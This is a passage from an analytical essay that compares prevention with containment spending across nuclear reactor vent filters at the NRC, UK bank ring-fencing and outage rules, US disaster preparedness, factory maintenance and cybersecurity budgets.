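The staff's best estimate was that each reactor would have a relevant accident once in 50,000 years of operation. At that rate, there was about a 1.5% chance that at least one of the 31 reactors would have such an accident in the 25 years they had left on average.

To value the benefit to public health, the staff added up the radiation doses of everyone within 50 miles, measured in rem. Averaged over all years, including the great majority with no accident, a filter would avert 8.2 rem per reactor per year. The NRC valued each rem at $2,000. Because it discounted future benefits by 3% a year, 25 years of benefit counted as 17.6:

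8.2 × $2,000 × 17.6 = about $290,000

The staff valued the other benefits in a similar way.

| Per reactor | Stronger vent | Stronger vent with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | $0.15m | $0.29m |
| Workers' health | $0.01m | $0.02m |
| Property outside the plant | $0.35m | $0.60m |
| Property at the plant | $0.27m | $0.43m |
| Total benefit | $0.78m | $1.34m |
| Total cost, including upkeep | $2.03m | $16.13m |
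| Net | -$1.25m | -$14.8m |

The filter would cost twelve times as much as it was worth. Its benefit looks tiny for a nuclear disaster, but the figures imply that it would avert about $3.8bn of harm in each accident. The low probability shrinks that to $1.34m. At this probability, every $1m spent on containment has to avert $2.8bn of harm per accident to break even:

$1m ÷ (0.00002 × 17.6) = $2.8bn

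A filter would have to avert about $46bn. Very few containment measures could pass such a test, however well they worked.

The result depends heavily on the probability of an accident, which nobody can measure directly. If accidents were ten times as likely, the benefit would rise to $13.4m but still be less than the cost. If the NRC also doubled the dollar value it assigns to each rem, as it was considering, the benefit would exceed the cost by about $350,000.

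The size of the harm was uncertain too. In one pessimistic simulation, in which the pool and water sprays trapped little radioactive material, the economic damage was $33bn. Averting that would be worth $11.6m per reactor even at the original probability, and similar assumptions raised the public health benefit to $2.8m. With the benefits at the plant itself, the total would be almost $15m, close to the filter's cost. But some people in the discussions thought a filter would cost $30m to $45m, about two to three times the total benefit.

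### Reasons the staff could not price

The staff recommended filters anyway. They argued that the containment structure should guard against errors in estimates of how well prevention works, and that a structure likely to fail after a meltdown offered little such protection. Their calculation also left out accidents at several reactors on one site, such as the one at Fukushima.

The staff also expected a filter to make an accident easier to manage. Officials may hesitate to open a vent if the gas will contaminate nearby towns, and would be more confident about opening it if a filter removed most of the radioactive material. Fewer people might have to leave their homes, and those who left could return sooner. They added that most countries with these reactors had installed filters or planned to, so the technology already existed.

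Uncertainty about the probability of an accident is a fair reason for caution, but the staff had already tested a probability ten times higher, and the filter's benefits still did not justify its cost. A filter would also make decisions easier during an accident, and the delays at Fukushima suggest that this benefit could be large. But reasons without numbers can justify almost any expense, which is a problem for a regulator. After a hearing in January 2013, the NRC's commissioners asked the staff to list earlier cases in which such reasons had outweighed an unfavorable calculation.

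### The case against filters

At that hearing, Maria Korsnick of the power company Constellation gave the industry's view. "The best way to prevent land contamination is to prevent fuel damage," she said, and plants were already buying portable pumps and generators to do that (NRC, *Briefing on Venting Systems for Mark I and II Containments*, 2013).

Korsnick's main technical objection was that a filter cleans only the gas that passes through it. If molten fuel falls to the floor of the containment structure and nobody cools it, it can melt through the wall, and radioactive material will escape without passing through the filter. Pumping in water cools the fuel and washes particles out of the gas while the gas is still inside. She therefore wanted the NRC to set a standard and let each plant meet it with water, careful venting or, where an analysis justified one, a filter.

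She also warned against a vent that opens and stays open. Once the steam inside condensed, the pressure could fall below atmospheric pressure, and outside air would flow in and mix with the hydrogen. Operators would need to open and close the vent six to eight times in the first day.

The industry had a clear interest in this conclusion because it would have paid for the filters. But the NRC's independent advisory committee also thought that the risk did not justify extra measures to reduce releases. The staff replied to the committee in the NRC's *Response to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Letter*. Not every company was opposed, either. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which runs a plant much like Fukushima's, had set aside space for a filter building while it studied whether a filter was worthwhile.

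The industry preferred prevention, but it also argued that pumping water onto fuel that has already melted, which is itself a way to contain damage, would do more good than filtered vents for less money.

### The decision, 2013 to 2015

On 19 March 2013 the NRC announced that its commissioners had ordered stronger vents and left the decision on filters to a slower rulemaking process, due to finish by March 2017. The staff were to study both filters and ways to achieve a similar reduction in radioactive releases with existing equipment.

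National Geographic's *U.S. Nuclear Regulators Defer Decision on Vent Filters* (2013) reports the vote as 3–2. *NRC Commissioners Vote Down Their Staff Recommendation*, by the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, reports it as 4–1 against ordering filters immediately. According to the group, only the chairman, Allison Macfarlane, supported an immediate order, while three commissioners preferred rulemaking and one, Kristine Svinicki, voted against the order.

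The stronger vents had also failed the staff's calculation, by $1.25m per reactor. The commissioners required them anyway in June 2013, in order EA-13-109. The order, the NRC's *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard to Reliable Hardened Containment Vents* (2013), cites the high chance that these containment structures would fail after a meltdown as an important reason. Plants had until June 2018 at the latest to strengthen the vent that draws gas through the pool. By June 2019 they had to add a second strong vent, which bypasses the pool, or show that they were unlikely to need one.

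Two years later the staff changed their minds about filters. Satorius (2015), in *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction*, told the commissioners that a new analysis had produced a lower probability of a meltdown after a long power cut than the earlier, generic estimate. The new analysis followed accidents step by step and included the portable equipment that plants had bought since Fukushima. The staff had also found that adding water prevented many of the failures in which gas would bypass a filter. Plants already planned to add water in response to the 2013 order, so this would cost little more.

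The new analysis compared the risk with the NRC's safety goals, which limit each person's chance of dying from an accident. The risk of a fatal cancer was less than a tenth of the limit, and both goals would still have been met if nobody evacuated. But this measure excludes people who lose a house and a business to contamination but stay healthy. Satorius acknowledged that filters would reduce how much land became uninhabitable and how many people were affected. The analysis also left out sabotage and terrorism.

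The staff still wanted a general rule requiring plants to be able to add water. In August 2015 the commissioners voted 3–1 not to put the proposed rulemaking out for public comment, according to the office of Senator Markey, who supported filters (Markey's office, 2015). Jeff Baran dissented. The vote ended the rulemaking, although the 2013 order remained in force.

### Europe and Japan

Several countries fitted filters after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl (1986), before Fukushima. National Geographic reported in 2013 that European countries and Japan required them on reactors of this kind. According to Satorius, a 2014 international survey found that most countries required filters at most of their nuclear plants, including some with larger containment structures.

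Satorius explains that these countries seem to have considered a filter justified if it would help in a severe accident, whereas the NRC multiplied that benefit by the small chance of needing the filter. The countries therefore did not necessarily expect more accidents. European guidance also treats managing severe accidents as a separate layer of safety and aims to avoid displacing people who live near a plant.

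A regulator that asks only whether a measure would help can end up requiring far too many, since nearly every barrier helps in some accident. But such a regulator is also protected if its estimate of the probability of an accident is badly wrong. The filters' popularity abroad shows that they were practical and affordable, but it is weak evidence that they were worth the money, because those countries did not apply the NRC's test.

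### Whether this was neglect

The decision not to require filters was defensible. Once a plant had the stronger vent, a filter would cost another $14.1m and add only $0.56m of benefit. The benefit would cover the cost only if accidents were about 25 times as likely as the staff estimated, or did far more harm. The commissioners also had a cheaper way to reduce releases. The best argument for requiring filters is that contaminated land might cost much more than the staff's central estimate, as in the $33bn simulation.

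The stronger vents are a more likely example of neglect. They would pay for themselves if accidents were 2.6 times as likely as estimated, and the staff thought the estimate could be off by even a factor of ten. The weakness of the containment structures was also already known. In 1989 the NRC encouraged Mark I plants to install hardened vents but did not address how they would work after a meltdown, and it concluded that accidents were too rare to justify more equipment. It did not require vents that could work in those conditions until after Fukushima.

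The NRC's rules also made measures to limit damage harder to approve than measures to prevent accidents. In 2012 the NRC classed reliable vents as necessary for "adequate protection" because they would help prevent a meltdown, and the law does not let the agency consider the cost of measures in that class. A proposal to make the same vents also work after a meltdown, however, had to pass a cost-benefit test. The NRC's guidelines screened many proposals by how much they would reduce the chance of core damage, and a filter does not reduce that chance. Senior managers let the filter proposal go forward anyway, but according to the guidelines, proposals to limit the harm from accidents had been rare compared with proposals to prevent them.

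Plant owners had little reason to install filters voluntarily. Of a filter's $1.34m benefit, only $0.43m was damage avoided at the plant, and most of the rest would have gone to the plant's neighbors. Existing insurance arrangements covered about $12bn of damage from an accident. To cover damage above that amount, Congress would have had to charge the industry more or use public money.

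## Ring-fencing banks

Since 2019 the largest British banks have had to keep household deposits and everyday payments in a separate company from their investment banking. Parliament required this separation, called ring-fencing, after the financial crisis of 2007–08. It is a form of containment that the banks must pay for. Governments have loosened it since 2025, and the Conservative Party wants to abolish it. But the Bank of England is also easing rules meant to stop banks from failing, so the loosening may not reflect a preference for prevention over containment.

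### How a trading loss reaches depositors

A hypothetical bank has lent £60bn to households and small firms and holds £40bn of trading investments. It funded these loans and investments with £56bn of customers' deposits, £39bn borrowed from professional investors and £5bn from its shareholders. The shareholders' money is the bank's capital, which absorbs losses first.

If the trading investments lose £8bn, the bank's capital is gone and it owes £3bn more than it owns. Depositors who hear about this withdraw their money. The bank can't sell thousands of 25-year mortgages quickly, so it soon runs out of cash, even though the mortgages are sound. Deposit insurance covers most households' savings, but a company can't rely on it to pay wages on Friday. The government must then either let payments stop or rescue the whole bank, including its trading business. In 2008 and 2009 the British government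 put £45.5bn into Royal Bank of Scotland. By the time it sold its last shares in 2025, it had recovered about £10bn less than it put in.

Capital requirements are mainly prevention. With £10bn from shareholders instead of £5bn, the imaginary bank would have survived. Ring-fencing leaves the size of the trading loss alone and changes who bears it:

| | Single bank | Ring-fenced bank | Investment bank |
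|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | £100bn | £60bn | £40bn |
| Deposits | £56bn | £56bn | £0 |
| Borrowing | £39bn | £1bn | £38bn |
| Capital | £5bn | £3bn | £2bn |
| Capital after an £8bn trading loss | -£3bn | £3bn | -£6bn |

The investment bank fails and its lenders lose £6bn, but the ring-fenced bank keeps all its capital and stays open. However, a trading loss of £4bn, which the single bank would have survived, would now make the investment bank fail unless the shareholders add money. Ring-fencing can therefore make one kind of failure more likely but less harmful.

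Ring-fencing also doesn't protect a bank from losses on its own mortgages. An £8bn loss on household loans would destroy the ring-fenced bank. Northern Rock, the British lender that suffered a run in 2007, specialized in mortgages and had no investment bank to separate.

Resolution is a second form of containment. The authorities take control of a failing bank and keep its essential services running while they sell, restructure or close the rest. In a "bail-in", they turn some of the bank's debt into shares. Converting £8bn of the single bank's debt would fill the £3bn hole and restore £5bn of capital, and depositors would keep their accounts.

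A bail-in works only if the bank has enough suitable debt, so the Bank of England requires large banks to issue it in advance. A ring-fenced bank must itself hold 75% to 90% of the loss-absorbing funds it would need if it stood alone, according to HM Treasury's review of ring-fencing, *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (May 2026).

### What the law required

The idea came from the Independent Commission on Banking, which the government set up after the crisis under the economist John Vickers. In 2011 it recommended ring-fencing and higher capital requirements. It estimated that its proposals would cost banks £4bn to £7bn a year but cost the economy only £1bn to £3bn. The difference arose largely because banks had been borrowing cheaply on the expectation of a rescue, and losing that subsidy would hurt them without making the country poorer.

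The commission put the average cost of financial crises at about £40bn a year. Even if the proposals cost £3bn a year, they needed to reduce that figure by only 7.5% to pay for themselves. This calculation overstates the benefit of ring-fencing, though, because the higher capital requirements would have produced some of it.

Parliament passed the law in 2013, and it took full effect on 1 January 2019. It applied to banks with more than £25bn of retail deposits. Five groups now have ring-fenced banks: Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander.

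A ring-fenced bank can take deposits, make payments and lend to households and ordinary companies. It generally can't trade for its own profit or lend to other financial institutions. The commission wanted the lending restriction because a bank that lends to traders is exposed to their losses even if it does no trading of its own.

Ring-fenced banks may sell simple derivatives, such as a contract that fixes the exchange rate for dollars an exporter will convert next month. They may use derivatives only to serve customers or manage their own risks, and their net market risk from these deals must stay below 0.5% of their own funds. A ring-fenced bank may deal with the investment bank in its own group only on the terms it would offer an unrelated firm. The rules also prohibit the two from sharing services and operational resources.

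### How governments loosened it

In March 2022, a panel led by Keith Skeoch, a former asset-management executive, delivered the independent review that the law required. It found that ring-fencing had made the big retail banks more resilient and easier to supervise. It recommended keeping the regime but making it less rigid, and aligning it over time with resolution, which had developed a great deal since 2011.

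In February 2025 the government raised the deposit threshold from £25bn to £35bn. It also exempted banks that are mainly retail and whose trading assets are below 10% of their core capital, unless they belong to a global group that regulators consider systemically important. It let ring-fenced banks invest in small companies and sell a few more kinds of derivative.

The May 2026 review went further, and its main proposal is a "New Growth Allowance", which would let ring-fenced banks do some business that the rules otherwise forbid. The limit would be 10% of a bank's risk-weighted assets for credit risk. Risk-weighting counts safer loans at less than their full value, so £100m lent to a reliable borrower might count as £50m. The Treasury says the allowance could unlock up to £80bn of financing for businesses and infrastructure.

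HM Treasury set out the details in July in a consultation, *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026), which has the same title as the review. The 10% would be calculated from a total that includes business done under the allowance. A bank with £90bn of risk-weighted loans could therefore add £10bn, a tenth of the new £100bn total.

The Treasury proposes to average the figures over 36 months, so that the limit doesn't fluctuate. Taken literally, this would allow a bank to do no such business for two years and then as much as 30% of risk-weighted assets for a year, because the three-year average would be 10%. Other limits on market risk might stop the bank before then, but the Treasury is also asking whether those limits need to change. A cap on the amount in any one quarter would prevent this.

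On the same day, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its plan to delete the rules against sharing services across the ring-fence. A group could then run both banks from the same data center. The PRA reasons that newer rules already require banks to keep critical services going during a financial failure.

Other changes need a new law. The Financial Services and Markets Bill would remove the PRA's duty to make a ring-fencing rule where other regulations already achieve the same purpose. The minister responsible explained in a letter to an opposition peer (Stockwood, 2026, *Financial Services and Markets Bill*) that it would also replace the word "insolvency" with "failure" in the purposes of the regime. The test under the existing law is whether a ring-fenced bank could carry on if the rest of its group became insolvent.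 The new wording would let the PRA consider that the authorities might rescue the investment bank through a bail-in, so that it could still provide services.

The bill passed from the Lords to the Commons on 15 September. By 27 November it had not completed its committee stage there, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026). The Treasury does not expect to finalize the growth allowance until 2027, after the bill becomes law.

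### The banks' case

In April 2025 the heads of HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander UK asked the chancellor to abolish ring-fencing. Barclays, which has the largest investment bank of the five groups, did not sign, and its chief executive defended the regime. Norman (2026) reported in *Reeves to make next steps on ring-fencing at Mansion House* that banks were still calling for an overhaul in July 2026, after the government had published its reforms.

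Their simplest argument is cost. Westminster Brief's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) reproduces a Lords debate of 8 July in which a Conservative peer cited an estimate from the Skeoch review that ring-fencing costs banks about £1.5bn a year. The money pays for running separate companies with duplicate management and for the investment bank's more expensive funding. The peer added that other major financial centers manage without a British-style ring-fence.

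The argument about growth concerns companies that outgrow their ring-fenced bank. These banks can lend to small firms and infrastructure projects, but a growing company may need a product they can't sell, and must then move to the investment bank or to a competitor. The investment bank can't use household deposits, which were about 0.7 percentage points cheaper than money from professional investors between 2010 and 2019. On a £10m loan, passing on the full difference would cost the company £70,000 a year. Banks have given the Treasury evidence that the gap may be considerably wider.

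However, part of the saving is not a real gain for the country. Deposits are cheap partly because the state backs the system that insures them, so depositors don't demand extra interest when their bank takes risks. If an investment bank could use those deposits, it would pay less for its funding, and the insurance system would carry more of its risk.

The evidence on growth is also thinner than one might infer from the £80bn figure, which is a maximum. Ring-fenced banks have made little use of their existing permission to invest in small companies, and HM Treasury notes that all of them are within the existing limit. Some of the business done under the allowance may simply move from the investment bank to the ring-fenced bank. The Treasury recognizes this risk and wants banks to publish how they use the allowance, including which sectors benefit and what share of clients are headquartered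 in the UK.

Some banks asked the Treasury to let the ring-fenced bank lend its spare cash to the investment bank without holding capital against the risk. Other banks worried that this would undermine depositors' confidence. The Treasury refused the request, which would have weakened the ring-fence more than any other. After working closely with the Bank of England, the government concluded that the change would make the two sides financially dependent on each other and make it harder to keep core services running in a failure. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, had also opposed abolishing the ring-fence in 2025.

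RPC (2026), an opinion from the committee that checks the quality of the government's impact assessments, found that the Treasury had not estimated the net value of the ring-fencing reforms, although it had done so for most of the bill. The Treasury said this part of the bill only enables later changes. Parliament is therefore considering how much protection to remove without an official estimate of that protection's value.

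### Whether resolution has made the fence unnecessary

The Conservative peer's best argument was that resolution now serves the purpose for which Parliament created ring-fencing. The peer said the Skeoch panel had credited resolution, not ring-fencing, with reducing the expectation that taxpayers would rescue big banks. A peer on the other side replied that the panel had still advised keeping ring-fencing.

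Both could be right, because the value of ring-fencing depends on how often resolution would fail. Suppose each of the five groups has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. A bank failure would cost the country £200bn if resolution did not work and nothing if it did. Ring-fencing would halve the £200bn. If resolution never worked, ring-fencing would save an average of £5bn a year across the five groups. Ring-fencing costs £1.5bn a year, so it pays for itself if resolution would fail more than three times in ten.

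All of these figures except the £1.5bn are invented, and changing them changes the answer a lot. If a group's chance of failing were only 0.5%, resolution would have to fail six times in ten. The calculation also leaves out a benefit the Treasury emphasizes, that a simple, separate retail bank is easier to resolve.

Trouble at two banks tested resolution in March 2023. Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, had reported capital equal to 14.1% of its risk-weighted assets at the end of 2022, well above its requirement. Customers still lost faith in the bank and withdrew their money. The Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready, and Credit Suisse had put its Swiss business in a separate subsidiary, partly so that the Swiss business could survive if the rest of the bank failed.

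They decided not to use the plan. They arranged for UBS, the largest Swiss bank, to buy Credit Suisse for SFr3bn, wiped out about SFr16bn of Credit Suisse's bonds, and had the state guarantee up to SFr9bn of UBS's possible losses. The state also backed large emergency loans. Taxpayers had taken on the risk but did not lose money, because UBS gave up the guarantees that August without having used them.

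Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, said that winding up the bank under the plan was legally possible but would have done considerable economic damage. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, later concluded that resolution had been a workable alternative. Even if the board is right, the plan was weak because ministers were afraid to be the first to try it on a global bank, and preparation had not removed that fear. Operators at Fukushima were also slow to open vents that would have released radioactive gas.

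Resolution went much better at the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank, an American lender to technology companies. The parent failed on Friday 10 March after a run. The Bank of England first planned to put the British arm into insolvency, which would have left many young companies unable to pay their staff, but by Monday morning it had used its resolution powers to sell the British arm to HSBC for £1. Customers kept access to about £6.7bn of deposits, and taxpayers paid nothing.

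This success is a poor guide to what would happen to a bank the size of Barclays, because Silicon Valley Bank UK held less than a fifth of the deposits that now trigger ring-fencing, and a much larger bank was willing to buy it. Separation also helped, because the British arm had become a subsidiary with its own capital in 2022, so the Bank of England had a complete bank to sell. But the sale also showed a drawback of rigid rules. The government had to relax ring-fencing requirements so that HSBC's ring-fenced bank could take over and fund the new business.

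Parliament has since made it easier to resolve small banks. A 2025 law lets the Bank of England recapitalize a failing one with money from the deposit insurance scheme, which later recovers it from the industry.

The experience of 2023 supports keeping a ring-fence around the largest banks, where resolution is least proven. It also suggests a danger in the new bill. If the PRA removes a ring-fencing rule because resolution covers the same risk, resolution becomes the only protection against that risk, and there would be none if officials lost their nerve about a bail-in. The ring-fence exists for scenarios outside the central one, and HM Treasury accepts that insolvency, though no longer its central scenario, cannot be fully ruled out.

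### Capital rules are loosening too

Policymakers have moved to relax banks' capital requirements, whereas a prejudice against containment would be expected to lead them to weaken only ring-fencing. In December 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, lowered its benchmark for banks' core capital from about 14% of risk-weighted assets to about 13%. In July 2026 the Bank set out plans for a "broad reform" of capital rules while warning of growing economic risks (Norman, 2026, *Bank of England to relax capital rules despite risks warning*).

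The committee is also reviewing the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total exposures, regardless of their risk. This may be a tighter limit than the risk-weighted ratio for a bank that holds mostly safe mortgages. Ring-fencing can make the problem worse by concentrating such mortgages in one company.

Easing capital rules somewhat could be sensible if banks' assets have become safer or if resolution has made a bank's failure less harmful. But capital matters more when the ring-fence is weaker. Resolution might justify a lower capital requirement or a weaker ring-fence, but using it to justify both counts the same improvement twice unless that improvement is large enough to offset the two changes together.

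Banking is a better example of underinvestment in containment when judged by what banks would choose for themselves. Four of the five banking groups wanted to abolish the ring-fence, which mainly benefits depositors, taxpayers and other businesses. But banks have much the same reason to resist capital requirements, so their lobbying is poor evidence that they particularly dislike containment. Fading memories of 2008 and a government seeking growth would weaken both capital requirements and ring-fencing.

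### Planning for an outage

A financially sound bank can still be unable to pay anyone if its computers fail. In April 2018 TSB, a British retail bank, moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system over one weekend, and up to 1.9 million people lost access to online banking. Regulators later fined the bank £48.65m. A staged migration would have exposed many of the faults while they affected fewer people.

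Since March 2022 British regulators have required banks, insurers and some other financial firms to assume that serious disruption will happen. Each firm must list its important services, such as sending customers' payments, and set an "impact tolerance" for each one, which is the most disruption the firm could allow before the harm became intolerable. The tolerance must include a length of time. The firm then identifies the people, computers and suppliers each service depends on and tests what would happen in a severe but plausible scenario. By 31 March 2025 firms had to be able to stay within their tolerances.

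Suppose a bank decides that its customers can go 24 hours without sending payments. It then simulates a ransomware attack on its main data center and finds that engineers would need 60 hours to rebuild the system. To satisfy the rule, the bank has to recover faster or find another way to make urgent payments. A better firewall wouldn't be enough, because the test starts after the attack has succeeded. Few other rules force an organization to spend on containment so directly. Such a rule would have kept Ireland's HSE from planning on the assumption that its computers would keep working.

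Each firm chooses its own tolerance, which weakens the rule because a generous tolerance is easier to meet. Supervisors can challenge the choice. The rule also limits how long each outage lasts but not how many occur. Nine large banks and building societies told a parliamentary committee that they had 158 computer failures between January 2023 and February 2025, lasting at least 803 hours in total. That averages about five hours each, so a bank with a 24-hour tolerance could have had many of them without breaching it.

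These rules will matter more if the PRA lets ring-fenced banks share services with the rest of their groups. The ban on sharing protects against computer failures as well as financial ones. The PRA would instead rely on rules for banks in financial difficulty, but ransomware can strike a bank with plenty of capital. If both sides of a group used the same data center and the same administrators' passwords, then even if the two companies were legally separate, an intruder who got into the investment bank could also shut down the ring-fenced bank.

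## Where spending after the event outweighs prevention

British banks prepare for outages in advance because their regulators require it. Elsewhere, organizations spend much of the money after a failure. Between 1985 and 2004, the US government spent about sixteen times as much on relief after natural disasters as on preparing for them. Manufacturers often put repairs ahead of maintenance, and a 2020 survey found that only about a fifth of corporate security budgets went to prevention. These cases suggest that organizations neglect prevention, but those that spend heavily afterward may also underfund containment, because most of the money spent after a disaster or breakdown pays for response instead.

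### What voters reward

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) examines whether American voters reward the president's party for spending on disasters. It matches federal spending, disaster damage and votes in about 3,100 counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief spending included payments to farmers for lost crops and grants for clearing debris, while preparedness spending included flood control, grants for reducing hazards and training for emergency crews.

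Counties differ in many ways that affect how they vote, so the researchers looked at changes within each county. When a county received more relief before one election than before the previous one, they checked whether the president's party did better there than the national swing and the party's past results in that county would predict. They also controlled for disaster damage.

Raising disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 a person in the three years before an election gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. For the country as a whole, Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1% increase in relief, about $122m over four years, would win about 4,500 votes, or one for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect, even when a project began and ended within one presidential term. Gasper and Reeves (2011) found that in elections from 1970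 to 2006, voters punished presidents and governors for severe weather damage, but reacted far more strongly to how those officials responded.

Voters may reward relief spending simply because they like receiving money. In Healy and Malhotra's data, only relief paid directly to individuals won votes, while relief for a whole community, such as debris removal, did not. A grant to strengthen a family's own roof might be more popular than a levee, but only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to test this.

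Preparedness was good value even though it won no votes. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47bn a cycle, and preparedness spending averaged $670m over two cycles, so each extra dollar saved:

(0.00105 × $47bn) ÷ (0.01 × $670m) = about $7.37

Flood defenses last for more than one cycle. Healy and Malhotra included the savings from later cycles, allowing for 4% annual interest and 6% annual wear, and estimated that each dollar spent saves about $15 in total.

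The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the first cycle alone. It is also an average, and the next project might save less if the government has already done the most urgent ones. Even so, another dollar spent on preparedness would stop paying for itself only after the government had gone well beyond its best projects.

Before the 1988 election, the government spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. By 2004 this had fallen to 5 cents, or 1 cent excluding a fire department grant program that mostly concerned terrorism.

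That ratio would not prove neglect without the estimate of savings, because even a government that prepared perfectly would face a large relief bill after a bad hurricane. Healy and Malhotra say they do not know the best balance between relief and preparation.

Voters sometimes support preparation. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, Californians approved a $4.1bn bond for flood control with 64% of the vote. It passed easily in Los Angeles, even though most of the levees it would repair were far away. In New Orleans, 30% of residents in late 2006 named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there put hurricane protection first. The two polls asked different questions, so the true drop in concern was probably smaller.

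### How repairs crowd out maintenance

Many private firms also favor repairs over prevention, even though they have no voters to please. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen detailed case studies of companies to explain how this happens.

Suppose a factory crew runs a machine for 36 hours a week and maintains it for 4. The machine makes 100 parts an hour, or 3,600 a week. Managers want 4,000, so the crew skips maintenance and runs the machine for all 40 hours. Output immediately rises to 4,000 because a neglected machine takes time to wear out.

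Now suppose the machine loses 3% of its speed each week. By the fifth week the crew is making about 3,540 parts, fewer than when it started. Managers see a bigger shortfall and press the crew harder, but it has no spare hours left. Stopping for maintenance would reduce output further before it helped, so the crew keeps going and the machine gets worse. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

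Managers can easily draw the wrong lesson from the first few weeks. In one of Repenning and Sterman's examples, managers need six more hours of work from each worker every week. The workers find two hours by shortening breaks and four by cutting training and improvement work. The managers see only that output has risen by six hours' worth, and conclude that the workers had been slacking. When output falls months later, they blame the workers again and apply more pressure.

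Promotions then entrench the habit. The firm promotes people who rescue late projects or restart broken production lines, while people who prevent breakdowns have no rescue to show for their work. Those who are promoted tend to promote others like themselves.

By 1991, the chemical company Du Pont was spending 10% to 30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, but its plants' running time was 10% to 15% lower. Its mechanics spent much of their time repairing breakdowns. The company developed a game in which employees ran an imaginary plant and saw what happened when they skipped planned maintenance. At plants that had adopted the program by the end of 1993, direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%, but rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants. Better-managed plants may have been quicker to adopt the program, which would exaggerate its benefit.

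BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, used the same game. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, which would have ended many such programs, but managers had learned from the game to expect it. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. One team stopped the refinery from burning off butane, which its members had known how to do for eight years. The job took two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5m a year.

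In a factory, maintenance is prevention and emergency repair is response. Factories also contain damage by keeping spare parts and stocks of half-finished goods, so that later stages can keep working when an earlier one breaks down. Du Pont held too many spare parts but still had to pay for rush deliveries of critical ones. A manager at an electronics plant said that supervisors wanted large stocks because the production line was so unpredictable. These firms did too little prevention despite having plenty of containment, though not always the right kind.

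Stocks of parts help a supervisor meet this week's target, which may explain why factories buy them so readily. They can also hide the need for prevention. At the electronics plant, workers sometimes found a fault only after making a pile of defective parts.

### What security budgets pay for

The Ponemon Institute's *The Economic Value of Prevention in the Cybersecurity Lifecycle* (2020) is often cited for the claim that companies neglect prevention in computer security. The institute invited 16,771 security and technology staff to take part in December 2019 and used 634 of their responses. On average, respondents said 21% of their security budgets went to prevention. The press release on Business Wire contrasted this with the other 79%.

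Deep Instinct, which sells software for preventing attacks, paid for the survey. The survey's definition of prevention was narrow, covering mainly stopping malicious programs before they run, which is close to what the company sells. "Remediation", with another 10% of the budget, meant making sure the organization could prevent future attacks. Counting that as prevention would raise prevention's share to 31%.

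The largest share, 29%, went to what the Ponemon Institute calls containment. The institute defines this as starting only after someone has identified a threat, so much of it is response. Respondents may have included barriers that their organizations bought in advance, but the survey had no separate question about them.

The report's estimates of how much prevention saves are even less reliable. It says that a phishing attack, which tricks someone into giving access or information, costs $832,500. It also says that 18% of this goes on prevention, so preventing the attack would save the other 82%. But 18% is also the share of victims who said they had dealt with the attack at the prevention stage, and the two percentages match for all five kinds of attack in the report. The report seems to have used a share of organizations as if it were a share of costs.

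*Cybersecurity prevention can save your company $682K* (Bernard, 2020) quotes Larry Ponemon, the institute's chairman, as saying that companies are better at containing attacks because containment "is perceived to be more accountable". He may mean that a security team can more easily point to an attack it contained than to one that never happened. About three quarters of respondents agreed that their organization concentrated on detection because prevention seemed too difficult. If they were right about the difficulty, spending less on prevention could be sensible.

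*Information Technology and Cybersecurity Funding* (2024), from the White House budget office (OMB), breaks down a proposed $12.3bn in cybersecurity spending for the main civilian agencies in 2025. No security company paid for the report. It uses categories from a framework by NIST, the federal standards agency. "Identify" covers finding out what machines and weaknesses an agency has, and "Protect" covers safeguards.

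| Purpose | Ponemon Institute survey, 2019 | US civilian agencies, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Not listed | 29% |
| Prevention or Protect | 21% | 10% |
| Detection | 26% | 42% |
| Containment after detection, or Respond | 29% | 13% |
| Recovery | 14% | 2% |
| Remediation | 10% | Not listed |
| Other | Not listed | 4% |

Detection gets by far the most federal money. This may be partly because the Department of Homeland Security, which has a quarter of the total budget, helps to monitor other agencies' networks as well as its own. Recovery gets the least, at $296m. Its funding was due to fall by 7% from 2024 while the total rose by 10%. The total has changed little since then, at about $12.5bn in 2026 and a requested $12.2bn in 2027, according to FedScoop.

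The table does not establish that agencies neglect containment, because NIST's framework puts containment measures such as backups and network segmentation under "Protect", together with preventive measures such as login checks. Assuming that all the recovery money was spent on preparing in advance, containment's share of the budget could be anywhere from about 2%, if none of the "Protect" money paid for it, to about 12%, if all of it did. In the latter case, prevention would get only whatever part of "Identify" supports it.

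### Whether prevention or containment goes shorter

Organizations pay for containment before a failure, so a fair test of whether they underspend on it must exclude relief checks, emergency repairs and the cost of chasing an intruder who has already got in. Otherwise, an organization with no barriers or backups that pays heavily for every failure would appear to spend generously on containment. Firefighting budgets cause the same confusion in wildfire policy.

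The factories that Repenning and Sterman describe neglected prevention more than containment. American disaster policy is harder to judge because Healy and Malhotra count both as "preparedness". If the failure is a flooded town, a levee is prevention, while raising the houses above the likely water level is containment. Healy and Malhotra's estimate therefore suggests that the government spent too little on at least one of them.

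The study separately examined programs meant to improve disaster response, such as training and contingency planning, which count as containment. These had no detectable effect of their own on later damage. But the study measured damage to property and crops, and a well-trained crew may save lives without preventing much property damage.

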